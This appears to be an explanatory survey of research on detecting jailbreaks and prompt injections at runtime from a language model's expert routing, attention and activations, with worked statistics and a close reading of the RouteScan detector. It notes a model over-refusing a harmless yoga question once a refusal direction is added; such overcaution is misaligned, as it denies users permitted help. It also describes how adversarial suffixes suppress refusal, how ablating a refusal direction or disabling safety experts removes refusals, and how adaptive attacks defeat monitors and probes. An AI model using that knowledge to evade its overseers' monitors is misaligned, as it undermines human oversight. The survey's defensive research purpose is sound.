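# Detecting adversarial inputs from a language model's routing, attention and activations at runtime

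## How a model's internal pathway can be watched while it runs

Runtime monitoring of a language model's internals means recording some of the numbers the model computes while it processes a request, and using them to judge whether the request is an attack. A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, passing its input through dozens of layers of arithmetic. Each layer computes a vector for every token, weights that link tokens to one another and, in many recent models, a choice of which parts of the network to run. It is an open question whether these results differ measurably when someone is trying to subvert the model, and whether any difference is reliable enough to detect attacks.

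Monitoring a model's internal vectors is appealing partly because it is cheaper than having a second language model read every conversation, which may double the provider's bill if the second model is as capable as the first. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the monitored model has already generated these vectors while answering, so the only extra expense is a small classifier that reads them.

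Another reason to monitor a model's internals is that this might catch attacks that text filters miss. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, argue that guard models, which classify text as harmful or harmless, cannot detect strings of meaningless characters that change how a model behaves. A filter that measures how improbable the text is will often catch those strings. But attackers can also write in fluent prose, which gives both kinds of filter little evidence of an attack. The hope is that the model still processes such a prompt in an unusual way.

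### One prompt in one layer

Take the prompt "How do I sharpen a kitchen knife?" The model splits it into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps four thousand numbers. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write a layer as two additions:

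x′ = x + Attention(x and the streams of all earlier tokens)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The MLP, or feed-forward block, works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's stream into probabilities for the next token. Any vector an observer reads along the way is called an activation, or hidden state. The activation norm is the vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Two activations can have the same norm but point in different directions, so a detector may use the length, the direction or both.

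Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has many attention heads that run in parallel. A head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for that token and each earlier one. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, rescales the results, and converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1, called attention weights. At the question mark in the sample prompt, some head might put most of its weight on "knife". Attention entropy, −Σ a·log₂ a over the weights a, measures how spread out the weights are. It is 0 bits if all the weight is on one token and 3 bits if the weight is spread evenly over eight tokens.

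In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, a set of smaller networks called experts replaces the single feed-forward block in most layers, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, give the standard form:

s = W·x + b (one score per expert)

S = the k experts with the highest scores

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), where i is in S and the sum runs over S

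output = Σ gᵢ·Eᵢ(x), again over S

Here W and b are numbers learned in training, and Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The router picks the experts that scored 2 and 1, so only those two run, and their outputs enter the sum with weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

Real models have far more experts. Mixtral, an early open model, has eight per layer and uses two per token, according to *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026). OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b uses four of 32. *Kimi K3*, a very large open-weight model from July 2026, uses 16 of 896, according to its model card.

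To compare prompts of different lengths, a monitor needs a summary of the router's choices of experts. *ROUTESCAN* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts how many of the prompt's tokens go to each expert in a layer during prefill, the stage in which the model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything. With T tokens and k experts per token, the counts add up to T × k, so the total varies only with the prompt's length. Dividing each count by the total gives the routing distribution. This distribution is noisy for short prompts and steadier for longer ones. In gpt-oss-20b, for example, a ten-token prompt produces only 40 assignments per layer across 32 experts.

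Routing carries a lot of information about the input. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, ran gpt-oss-20b over 100 million tokens of web text and trained a second network to reconstruct the text from the expert choices alone. On unseen passages of 32 tokens, the second network recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly. A simpler decoder that treated each token in isolation recovered 63.1%.

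An attack could change the routing in many ways, but much of the routing depends simply on which words are present. The developers of Mixtral found that expert choice often follows syntax more than subject matter. A prompt with odd vocabulary or grammar may therefore have an unusual routing distribution even if it is harmless. The standard route is also poor evidence of which experts would work best for a token. When Yoon and colleagues compared it with 32 sampled alternatives on hard mathematical reasoning, it was the best of the 33 for only 0.8% of the tokens that were most difficult for the model.

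The standard transformer layer is also becoming less common. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers use linear attention, which carries forward a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens, and the model's layers can selectively read the residual streams of earlier layers. A detector built on ordinary attention weights could use at most 24 of that model's layers.

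### What a serving system exposes

An operator may not be able to read a signal that the model has computed. Providers run models on inference engines, software that strips out whatever slows generation down. The standard version of vLLM, a popular open-source engine, gives no general access to the model's internals. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a plug-in that provides this access.

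Attention is the hardest of the three signals to obtain. For a prompt of L tokens, the full table of weights has L × L entries per head, and modern engines avoid storing it by computing it in small tiles and discarding each tile immediately after use. The plug-in by Ko and colleagues therefore saves the queries and keys and recomputes the weights afterwards for a chosen list of heads (about forty in their example configuration). vLLM (2026) describes another plug-in, glassbox, which extracts summary statistics of the attention table without building the table. It does this for a few heads and, in the sample settings, once every 32 or 64 generated tokens. So although the engine has already computed the attention weights, the monitor must repeat some of the arithmetic.

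Activations do exist in memory, but they take up a lot of space. In *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, Schmitt-Ulms calculates that activations from four layers of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 268 megabytes for an 8,000-token prompt. vLLM's built-in extraction covers only the prompt, but ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* presents a tool that also captures the residual stream while the model writes its answer. A detector can avoid most of the storage problem by computing its score immediately and keeping only the score.

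Expert choices are the most compact record. The feature documented in vLLM's *Routed Experts Replay* returns the identity of every chosen expert for every token and layer, and reduces throughput by about 2%. Its buffer takes some 14 megabytes per processor for about 8,000 tokens, 40 layers and 22 experts per token, roughly a twentieth of the activation figure above. However, the developers built it for training, and it delivers the record only when the request has finished. It therefore suits later audits, but stopping an answer before the user sees it would take a different mechanism. Given how much text Nuriyev and Kulp recovered, a log of expert choices could also expose users' prompts, so an operator who keeps one should guard it as carefully as the prompts.

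### Attacks, and the refusal direction

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input written to get the help anyway. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists many varieties, including role-play, instructions never to refuse, and requests in code or in a less common language. An adversarial suffix is a string, often gibberish, that an attacker adds to the end of a forbidden request. The attacker finds it by running a computer search for characters that make the model begin its reply with agreement. A prompt injection is meant to override the instructions of the model's user or operator. NIST calls it indirect when the attacker plants the text in a web page or document that the model will read, in which case the user may be the victim.

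According to NIST, some jailbreaks work because encoded or translated requests fall outside the examples on which developers taught the model to refuse, but within what it can understand. Such inputs might therefore look unusual internally, so monitoring the model's internal activity could help detect them. However, inputs outside the safety training are not necessarily unusual in ordinary traffic, since many harmless users write in less common languages or paste in encoded text.

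The refusal direction gives a more specific reason for optimism. To find it, Arditi and colleagues averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then took the difference between the averages. They did this at each layer and several token positions, and kept the difference vector that worked best in tests. In 13 open chat models, removing this direction from the residual stream largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga can be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues also found that adversarial suffixes suppress the direction. A detector can therefore look for requests whose activations lack the usual refusal signal or carry it in only some layers.

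Treating refusal as a single direction is probably a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of several sets of prompts that a model should not comply with, and does not claim that any of these directions is the mechanism that causes refusal.

### Three meanings of "drift"

People who propose to watch for drift in a model's internals may have any of three things in mind.

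A monitor can look for a single request that departs from the norm by comparing the prompt's routing, attention or activations with those of ordinary prompts and scoring the difference. Most of the published evidence concerns this kind of monitoring. "Departure" is more accurate than "drift" here because nothing changes over time.

A conversation can also move away from its starting point over many turns. NIST describes Crescendo, an attack that uses a series of seemingly benign prompts to lead a model to produce what it would have refused at the outset. A detector that scores each message separately may find nothing wrong with any of them. Scoring how the model's internal statistics change over the conversation is also difficult, because they change in innocent text too. When glassbox's developers had a very small model continue a sentence about the future of artificial intelligence, a measure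 of how sharply one head's attention concentrated on a single pattern fell from 12.2 to 5.3 within 48 tokens.

The word can also refer to a slow change in all traffic. Users find new uses for a product, or the developer updates the model, which shifts every activation. This is a maintenance problem for the detector, not a sign of attack, and it can be severe. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalised badly to long ones, and any provider will see prompts lengthen once customers start pasting in whole documents.

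### Anomaly detectors and probes

The term "activation monitoring" often covers two designs that serve different purposes. One is an anomaly detector, which models ordinary inputs and flags any that are far from them. It can measure this with Mahalanobis distance, which scales distance from the average by how much the data usually vary in each direction. An anomaly detector needs no examples of attacks, so in principle it can catch new kinds, but it will also flag harmless inputs that are unusual enough.

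A probe is a small classifier trained on activations from labelled examples of attacks and harmless inputs. It detects the pattern that separated the two in training, so an input can be very unusual without triggering it. But what it detects depends on those examples, and there is no reason to expect a probe trained on requests for help with cyberattacks to detect a jailbreak about something else.

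Lv and colleagues used hardware measurements that track how much work each expert does. They paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same structure, changing only the harmful expressions. A method that arranged the measurements without labels placed the two members of a pair close together, but a method that had the labels found a direction that separated harmful from harmless quite well. The measurements therefore contained information about harmfulness, but it was not what made them vary most, so a detector that only measures how unusual an input is could easily have missed it.

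Some systems fall in between. Derya and Sunar, for example, calibrate a distance-based detector on harmless and openly harmful prompts, but not on jailbreaks. Results from such a detector are therefore better evidence of how it handles new attack methods than of how it handles new topics.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Both designs give each input a score. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system flags every input that scores above it. Suppose a detector gives five harmless inputs the scores 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.70, and four attacks the scores 0.35, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of attacks it misses.

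| Threshold | Harmless inputs flagged | False positive rate | Attacks missed | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 2 of 4 | 50% |

AUROC, which doesn't require a fixed threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. The four attacks and five harmless inputs form 20 pairs. The attack at 0.35 scores higher than three of the harmless inputs, the one at 0.60 scores higher than four, and the other two score higher than all five. The attack therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

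Researchers like AUROC because it lets them compare detectors whose scores have different scales, but on its own it is a poor guide to deployment. The detector above has an AUROC of 0.85 but misses half the attacks when the operator allows no false alarms. Operators can allow very few, because attacks are rare among real requests. Small test sets can't measure such low false positive rates. With five harmless inputs, the lowest observable rate above zero is 20%, and with a thousand it is 0.1%.

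### What each kind of evidence can show

The simplest studies measure some internal quantity and report that its average differs under attack, such as jailbreaks using certain experts more. This shows that a signal exists, but not that it can be used to sort individual prompts, because two groups can have clearly different averages and still overlap almost entirely.

A detection experiment has a detector separate attacks from harmless inputs and counts its errors. The result is established only for the attacks and harmless inputs tested, and the choice of harmless inputs matters more than readers tend to assume. If the attacks are long role-play scripts and the harmless inputs are one-line questions, a detector can score well by measuring only length. Harder tests use hard negatives, which are harmless inputs that closely resemble harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues chose to work on cyberattacks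 partly because attackers' requests look so much like network defenders' requests.

Adversarial tests check whether a detector still works when the attacker designs the attack with it in mind. Derya and Sunar broke a defence that had stopped every attack in some of its developers' own tests, using an attack built around the defence's two scores. If a defence survives such a test, we know only that particular attackers failed with a particular amount of computing power. That falls short of a guarantee, but it is much stronger evidence than a high AUROC against a fixed list of old jailbreaks.

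Deployment reports show that a detector can run on real traffic without excessive overhead. They are less informative about the attacks it misses, because the operator has no list of them. Kramár and colleagues report that their work informed the probes now running in Google's Gemini, but also that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

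## Measurements of expert routing on harmful and jailbreak prompts

Expert choices take up less storage than attention or activations, and several research groups have recorded them on harmful and harmless prompts without building a detector. Their measurements are a first check on whether routing contains a signal that a monitor could use. The groups disagree, partly because harmful prompts tend to differ from harmless ones in subject, wording and length as well as in intent.

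### Jailbreaks compared with plainly harmful requests

*SAFEx* (2025) reports the most encouraging result, and one of the earliest. Lai, Liao and colleagues ran MoE models on three sets of prompts: plainly harmful requests from public benchmarks, the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks, and harmless requests. For each set, they counted how often each expert processed a token, in both the prompt and the model's answer.

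Such counts depend on which prompts are in the sample. The researchers therefore drew several samples from each set, listed the most-used experts in each sample, and kept only the experts that were on every list. When they skipped this precaution for Qwen3-30B-A3B, they got a noticeably different set of experts.

In Mixtral, Qwen3-30B-A3B and deepseek-moe-16b-chat, the most-used experts on jailbreaks differed from those on plainly harmful requests. In Mixtral, the top experts' shares were also more uneven on jailbreaks. Harmless requests produced a pattern much like that of plainly harmful ones.

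If this holds up, it suits an anomaly detector rather well, because the inputs that stand out would be the ones written to get past refusal. The detector would miss plainly harmful requests, but the four models in the study's refusal tests refused between 71% and 94% of those, so missing them matters fairly little.

However, the study had no harmless requests rewritten in the same way as the jailbreaks, so the shift may only show that routing responds to contrived scenarios and odd phrasing, which harmless users also write. The counts also include the answers, so the shift could reflect the different text a model writes when it complies rather than refuses. But the models presumably answered the harmless requests and refused most of the plainly harmful ones, and those two sets had similar routing, which weakens this second explanation.

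Lai and colleagues then interpreted experts used often on both kinds of harmful prompt as recognising harmful content, and those used often only on plainly harmful requests as controlling refusal. Classifiers trained on the first group's outputs separated harmful from harmless prompts better than classifiers trained on the outputs of randomly chosen experts. Disabling the second group made every model refuse less often. This is decent evidence that some experts matter for safety. But the first group may include experts used just as often on harmless prompts, since its definition doesn't exclude them. Even if such experts compute something relevant to safety, they wouldn't help a routing monitor, which needs experts whose use changes on harmful prompts.

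### How far apart the averages are

*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* gives figures for the overall size of the routing difference, which charts of the busiest experts don't show. It covers only ten harmless and ten harmful prompts. Mixtral's 32 layers of eight experts make 256 layer-expert pairs. The paper's author, Siddiky, computed each prompt's routing distribution in every layer, ranked the pairs by their shares, and counted how many it took to cover 80% of all routing. He did this for each prompt separately and for each group's average. If Mixtral used all its experts equally, the count would be 205 and the five highest shares would add up to 0.625.

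| Measure | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs covering 80% of routing, group average | 176 | 174 |
| Sum of the five highest shares, group average | 1.226 | 1.283 |
| Pairs covering 80% of routing, mean of single prompts | 151.1 | 154.3 |
| Sum of the five highest shares, mean of single prompts | 1.647 | 1.543 |

Harmful prompts appear to concentrate on slightly fewer experts when routing is averaged over each group, but to spread across more experts when prompts are measured individually. The direction of the difference depends on the order of averaging, so it is weak evidence for either conclusion.

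Routing also looks considerably more concentrated in single prompts than in the group averages. This is partly because different prompts favour different experts, which averaging evens out, and partly because short prompts are noisy.

Siddiky also called a pair group-preferential if its average share differed by at least 0.05 between harmless and harmful prompts and was at least 0.08 in the group with the higher share. Under this rule, 22 pairs were preferential to harmless prompts, 18 to harmful prompts, and 216 to neither. He chose both thresholds by inspecting the same data and describes the rule as a heuristic.

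In October, a larger study, *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity* (Siddiky, Zhu and Dong, 2026), compared 500 harmless and 500 harmful prompts in five models, whose pools range from 256 to 6,144 layer-expert pairs. In all five, the share of the pool needed to cover 90% of routing was 2 to 7 percentage points smaller for harmful prompts. Still, the two groups shared four to seven of their ten most-used experts. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the groups, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, was between 0.007 and 0.041. In Mixtral, routing within layers was slightly more concentrated for individual harmful prompts than for harmless ones, which reverses the earlier result from the ten-prompt groups.

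Even these differences may have little to do with harm. The harmful prompts came from one public collection, AdvBench, and the harmless ones from another, AEGIS 2.0, so any difference in style between the collections would show up as a difference between harmful and harmless prompts. For example, routing would look more concentrated for a collection with more uniform wording.

The small divergences don't contradict *SAFEx*. AdvBench consists of harmful requests stated plainly, and *SAFEx* also found that such requests resembled harmless ones. Its finding that jailbreaks look different from both matters most for an alarm, but has had little testing.

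### Why frequent use need not matter for refusal

*Frequency Is Not Sensitivity* mainly examines whether refusal depends on the experts that harmful prompts use most. There is no strong reason to expect this. An expert that handles a common feature of grammar might run on nearly every harmful prompt without affecting refusal, while another might run on only one or two tokens and change whether the model refuses.

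To estimate influence, Siddiky and colleagues used gradients. They took the model's error L in predicting the tokens of a prompt, and asked how much L would change if the router's weights for a given expert changed very slightly:

G = average of |∂L/∂w| over the router weights w for that expert

The absolute value stops positive and negative effects from cancelling out. The researchers then ranked experts by how much higher G was on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, and again by the difference in how often they were used. They disabled equal numbers of experts from the top of each list and counted refusals on 100 new harmful prompts. Disabling experts from the gradient list weakened refusal more in 24 of 25 comparisons. In one model, OLMoE, disabling those from the frequency list increased refusals.

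G is only a rough guide to which experts control refusal, because it measures sensitivity in predicting the prompt rather than in refusing it. But the experiment is good evidence that frequency is a worse guide.

This matters less for an alarm than for someone trying to explain refusal, since an alarm can work from any reliable correlate of an attack. But it limits what an operator can infer from the alarm, because a large change in expert use may leave the model's safety behaviour untouched, and an attack might succeed by changing a few influential routing choices that hardly affect the counts. Monitoring G instead would take a lot of computation, because it requires a backward pass through the model for every prompt.

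### Safety or topic

Researchers also dispute whether the experts that respond to harmful prompts are responding to harm. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) found a few experts that ranked first much more often on harmful prompts, but the difference mostly disappeared when they counted every expert the router selected, and it was weakest in Mixtral. The formula in *SAFEx* also counts only one expert per token in each layer, although the models in its charts use two to eight. Some of the shift that Lai and colleagues saw may therefore depend on this way of counting.

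The opposing view is that the router mostly sorts requests by topic. In *RASET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that changing a request's topic altered routing far more than changing its harmful intent or whether the model refused it.

Both sides could be right about their own data. Harmful requests cover different subjects from ordinary ones, with more about weapons and fraud and less about cooking. A study that compares the two groups without matching their subjects will find experts that the router selects more often for harmful prompts, even if the router is insensitive to harm. The router would also select those experts for a novelist's question about poisons. Intent may still have a small effect, however, and Lv and colleagues' results on matched pairs suggest that a trained classifier can detect it even where an anomaly detector might miss it.

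### What routing follows

Topic is itself a loose description of what determines the expert choice. The router's scores for a token with activation x are W·x + b, so the scores of two tokens differ by

s₁ − s₂ = W·(x₁ − x₂)

Similar activations must produce similar scores, but very different activations can too, because the router's weight matrix W can turn a large difference in activations into a small difference in scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) confirmed both points in five models in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. They argue that expert choice simply reflects how the model arranges its activations, and is therefore at least as hard to interpret as the activations.

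The small number of router scores also limits what a routing monitor can detect. Mixtral's activations have 4,096 entries, but each router computes only eight scores, so those scores can depend on at most eight of the 4,096 dimensions. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) uses this fact to split activations into a part that affects the layer's expert choice and a part that cannot. In the middle layers of six models, information about a token's language, identity and position was almost entirely in the part that cannot affect the choice. An attack could therefore change an activation considerably without changing that layer's expert choice. The attack might still be detectable one layer later, because the part that cannot affect one layer's choice is a good predictor of the next layer's choice.

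Context affects routing more in later layers. Wang and colleagues put the word "apple" into an everyday sentence and into a passage about code. In its first layer, gpt-oss-20b sent both uses to mostly the same experts, and the overlap shrank in later layers. But routing in later layers isn't always more informative. In the late layers of the same model, a difficult exam question and an article about the history of Wimbledon used nearly identical experts during prefill. The routing diverged only once the model began answering the exam question. The researchers suspect that the fixed format in which gpt-oss begins its replies causes this similarity, and removing the chat template reduced it. In another model, they found that prompts with similar routing sometimes led to answers with very different routing, and that they couldn't predict from the prompt when this would happen. A monitor that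 checks only prefill would miss differences that appear only during the answer.

Even if routing follows topic, most experts don't seem to have a subject of their own. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), which introduced the Mixtral model, reported no obvious specialization by topic. Papers in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy papers had very similar routing distributions at every layer examined. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) repeated the test on gpt-oss-20b with about ten million tokens from 16 collections of text. A few experts strongly preferred one collection, such as computer code, but most received tokens from each collection roughly in proportion to its size.

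Lasy and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results with the apparently conflicting finding that topic changes routing so much. They broke activations down into thousands of narrower features and looked at the 20 that best predicted each expert's selection. In one layer of gpt-oss-20b, an expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters of meaning, compared with one for a true specialist and about 16.6 for random assignment. An expert thus handles an assortment of narrow, mostly unrelated subjects. Over millions of tokens, the differences between subjects average out, so two collections of text have similar routing. A single prompt has only a few subjects, so its routing can be quite distinctive, and an ordinary question on an unusual subject could set off a false alarm.

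The words in a prompt explain only part of its routing. Lasy and colleagues tried to predict a token's experts from the token alone and scored 0.30 on F1, a measure of accuracy that is 1 for perfect prediction, in a middle layer of gpt-oss-20b. Adding the previous token raised the score to 0.36, and using features of the activation raised it to 0.73. In the smaller OLMoE, the token alone scored 0.56. Other work suggests that both topic and form influence routing. *What Gets Activated* (2026) reports that words specific to a topic tend to go to experts associated with that topic, while *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts in deep layers that perform narrow structural jobs, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Elaborate formatting in a jailbreak could change the routing through such experts, but so could the formatting of a harmless input such as a spreadsheet.

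Wang and colleagues did find one measure that responds to abnormal text in general. The probability that the router gave to its top expert fell when they shuffled or reversed the tokens of 16 passages. The same might happen with gibberish suffixes, though filters for improbable text often catch those already. It may not happen with fluent jailbreaks, because their word order is normal.

Counting expert use layer by layer also discards information, because it doesn't record which tokens went from one expert to the next. When Ye and colleagues grouped tokens by their path through nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, the word "overseas" was grouped with its Chinese equivalents, although single experts handled many unrelated words. Even full paths would not show which neurons a token uses within each expert. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports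 that different kinds of text rely on largely different neurons within the experts they share.

### From group averages to a single request

Suppose that a prompt has 20 tokens and the model uses two experts per token, so each layer makes 40 assignments. An expert that usually receives 12.5% of them, as in a layer with eight equally busy experts, should get five. If the assignments are independent, the standard deviation of its share is

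√(0.125 × 0.875 / 40) ≈ 0.052

or about 5 percentage points. Anything from one to nine assignments would be unremarkable.

The assignments are not quite independent. A token's two experts must be different, which lowers the standard deviation slightly, to 4.8 points. But *Mixtral of Experts* reports that neighbouring tokens in the higher layers go to the same expert much more often than by chance, which raises the standard deviation. If 20 tokens carried only as much information as ten independent ones, it would be nearly 7 points.

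The gap of 0.05 that Siddiky used to call an expert group-preferential is therefore about as large as the noise in one short prompt, but he applied it to averages over ten prompts, which are less noisy. For 20-token prompts, the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about 0.023, so a gap of 0.05 is a little over two standard deviations. That would be fairly persuasive for one expert chosen in advance. Across 256 pairs, though, chance alone would produce about eight gaps that large, or roughly 26 if neighbouring tokens repeat experts as much as in the example above. Siddiky counted 40, so some of those preferences are probably real, but with ten prompts per group it is hard to tell which.

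Suppose one of them is real, and the expert receives 12.5% of assignments on harmless prompts and 17.5% on harmful ones. A study with enough prompts would establish this difference beyond doubt, but the difference would still be of little use for judging a single 20-token request. A rule that flags any prompt with at least 11 of its 40 assignments going to this expert would flag 0.8% of harmless prompts and only 8% of harmful ones.

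A detector can do better by combining many experts and layers. Longer prompts also help, because the standard deviation from sampling falls to about half a point at 2,000 tokens, and many role-play jailbreaks are long. But length doesn't remove the differences in subject and style among harmless prompts, which are likely to be the main source of false alarms for long prompts.

Group averages can thus suggest which experts and layers to monitor, but they cannot give the false positive rate at any threshold. That rate depends on how much individual harmless prompts vary, so measuring it requires scoring prompts one at a time, as Lv and colleagues did for *ROUTESCAN*.

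## A detection experiment that uses expert routing alone

Lv and colleagues' detector, RouteScan, scores each prompt individually, using only how much work each expert does. The first version of the study, from May 2026, covered two models. A revision that appeared by August covers four, including DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen1.5-MoE.

The experiment's design comes from a scenario in which a regulator wants to know whether people are using a provider's model for harm, but the provider cannot hand over prompts, answers or activations without exposing its users. The regulator therefore receives only a record of hardware activity. To produce such a record, Lv and colleagues put markers around an operation that each expert performs exactly once while the model reads the prompt. They used a profiling tool to count the threads (small parallel units of work) that the graphics processor, or GPU, ran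 inside each pair of markers.

The thread count rises in proportion to the number of tokens the expert processes, so it counts expert assignments indirectly. An operator who controls the inference engine could log the assignments directly and avoid the profiler, which added about 17.8% overhead, compared with 2.7% for the markers.

### From thread counts to a score

RouteScan first converts each layer's counts into the routing distribution p. It then computes four statistics for a layer with E experts:

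coverage = (number of experts with p > 0) / E

effective rate = exp(H) / E, where H = −Σ p·ln p

gap = coverage − effective rate

concentration = 1 − effective rate / coverage

H is the entropy of the routing distribution, computed with natural logarithms. The effective expert count, exp(H), is the number of equally used experts that would give the same entropy.

Suppose a layer has eight experts, and a prompt sends 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% of its assignments to four of them. H is 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.230 + 0.230 = 1.168, so the effective count is about 3.2. Coverage is 4/8 = 0.50, the effective rate is 0.40, the gap is 0.10 and the concentration is 0.20. If the four experts had received equal shares, the effective count would be 4 and the gap would be zero. If one had received 97% and the other three 1% each, the effective count would be 1.2, but coverage would still be 0.50.

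Some of these numbers will separate harmful from harmless prompts in one collection but not in another. To find the ones that carry over, Lv and colleagues scored each feature on the training collections. A feature scores well if it ranks harmful prompts apart from harmless ones by itself, and if the difference has the same sign in every collection and survives random resampling. The consistency part of the score is

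(0.5 + 0.5c)(0.5 + 0.5b)

where c is the share of collections in which the difference has its usual sign, and b is the share of six resampling rounds in which it stays stable. A feature with c = 0.75 and b = 0.5 keeps about 66% of its score. Features from the last layer also lose half their score, and those from earlier layers lose less, because the researchers suspected that late layers reflect quirks of the training data.

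RouteScan's feature selection is mild. It keeps the highest-scoring features until they account for at least 94% of the total score, and it gives each one at least three quarters of the maximum weight.

A logistic regression then combines the selected features into a single number s, which a calibration step converts into a risk score between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

Lv and colleagues fitted a and b (a different b from the one above) on validation prompts from the training collections, and RouteScan flags any prompt whose risk is at least 0.5. They used the test prompts only for the final measurement. An operator could therefore have chosen the threshold in advance, which makes the errors more informative than they would be with a threshold tuned on the test prompts.

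### Unseen collections and unseen wrappers

The harmful prompts came from public collections such as AdvBench, StrongREJECT and HarmBench. For each one, Lv and colleagues had GPT-4o write a harmless version with the same sentence structure. "How to create a bomb" became "How to create a chair", and a question about forging a prescription for OxyContin became one about a smoothie recipe. They used a second model to discard rewrites that were still harmful, and a similarity score to discard those that differed too much from the original in wording or length. They put all versions of a prompt in either the training data or the test data.

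In one set of tests, the researchers trained a detector on all but one of the collections and tested it on the one left out. They repeated this for each model on two types of GPU, training a new detector each time because the experts of different models don't correspond. The lowest AUROC in the revised study was 0.9189. The first version, which tested only two models, reported a minimum above 0.93.

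This is a respectable result for a detector that never sees a word of the prompt.

The other set of tests used jailbreaks with a wrapper (the text or disguise around the harmful request) that was absent from training. The training data included plainly harmful prompts and successful jailbreaks from AutoDAN, a program that evolves readable jailbreak text over many rounds. In the hardest case, AUROC was 0.954, but accuracy was 84.7%.

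### How a perfect AUROC can come with false alarms

For both sets of tests, Lv and colleagues report AUROC, accuracy and F1, which is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of attacks caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of attacks missed. An operator would rather know the false positive rate. It is possible to work this out if the test had equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, as the pairing suggests. Let t be the share of attacks caught, f the false positive rate and A the accuracy. Then

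A = (t + 1 − f) / 2

F1 = 2t / (1 + t + f)

and solving the two equations gives

t = F1·(1 − A) / (1 − F1)

f = t + 1 − 2A

In one jailbreak test on StrongREJECT requests, with DeepSeek-V2-Lite running on the RTX A6000 GPU, RouteScan had an AUROC of 1.0000, an F1 of 0.9265 and an accuracy of 0.9206. The formulas give t = 1.00 and f = 0.16, so RouteScan caught every attack but also flagged about 16% of the harmless prompts. Ten false alarms among 63 harmless prompts would reproduce the reported F1 and accuracy to four decimal places. Lv and colleagues do not state these error rates, which are calculated from the reported figures.

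The perfect AUROC is consistent with those false alarms. Every attack scored higher than every harmless prompt, but the threshold was chosen on other data and was lower than the scores of some harmless prompts. A higher threshold would have removed every error in this test. An operator could have noticed the problem without seeing any attacks, because the detector would have flagged far too much harmless traffic.

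Adjusting the threshold helps less when the scores overlap. The hardest wrapper to detect was PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request until the target complies. For PAIR, the same calculation gives a false positive rate of about 16% and a miss rate of about 15%.

The false positive rate also varied widely between collections, even though the detectors had the same design and nominal threshold and the harmless prompts came from the same rewriting procedure. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite on the A6000, the calculated rate is about 0.2% when AdvBench was the unseen collection and 22.5% when HarmBench was. Those rates would correspond to one false alarm in AdvBench's 520 pairs and 45 in HarmBench's 200. This variation would make it hard to promise an operator any particular rate, and a rate near 16% would rule out RouteScan as a standalone alarm on a service where nearly all requests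 are harmless.

### What RouteScan may have learned

RouteScan resembles a probe more than an anomaly detector, although it uses routing instead of activations. Lv and colleagues trained it on examples labelled for harm, so its success is weak evidence that attacks look unusual. Their main tests also used only harmful prompts and counterparts written specially to pair with them, with no ordinary traffic.

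Those partners control well for grammar but not for topic, since smoothies and OxyContin are different topics. In *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a linear classifier identified a prompt's type of task with over 92% accuracy from expert-use frequencies alone. RouteScan might therefore flag a pharmacist who asks how to store OxyContin. Testing on an unseen collection doesn't rule out this error, because the public collections cover many of the same topics, such as drugs, weapons and hacking.

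Lv and colleagues provide a little evidence on this point with a privacy test of what an outsider could learn from the thread counts of invented medical prompts. A model trained to reconstruct the text recovered no exact name, date or diagnosis in the 54 attempts that a language model judged. Classifiers also failed to tell whether a case was severe when the type of scenario was new to them. But a classifier that predicted whether a prompt concerned cancer still had an AUROC of 0.746. Adding up the counts over the whole prompt seems to remove most information about the wording but keep some about the topic.

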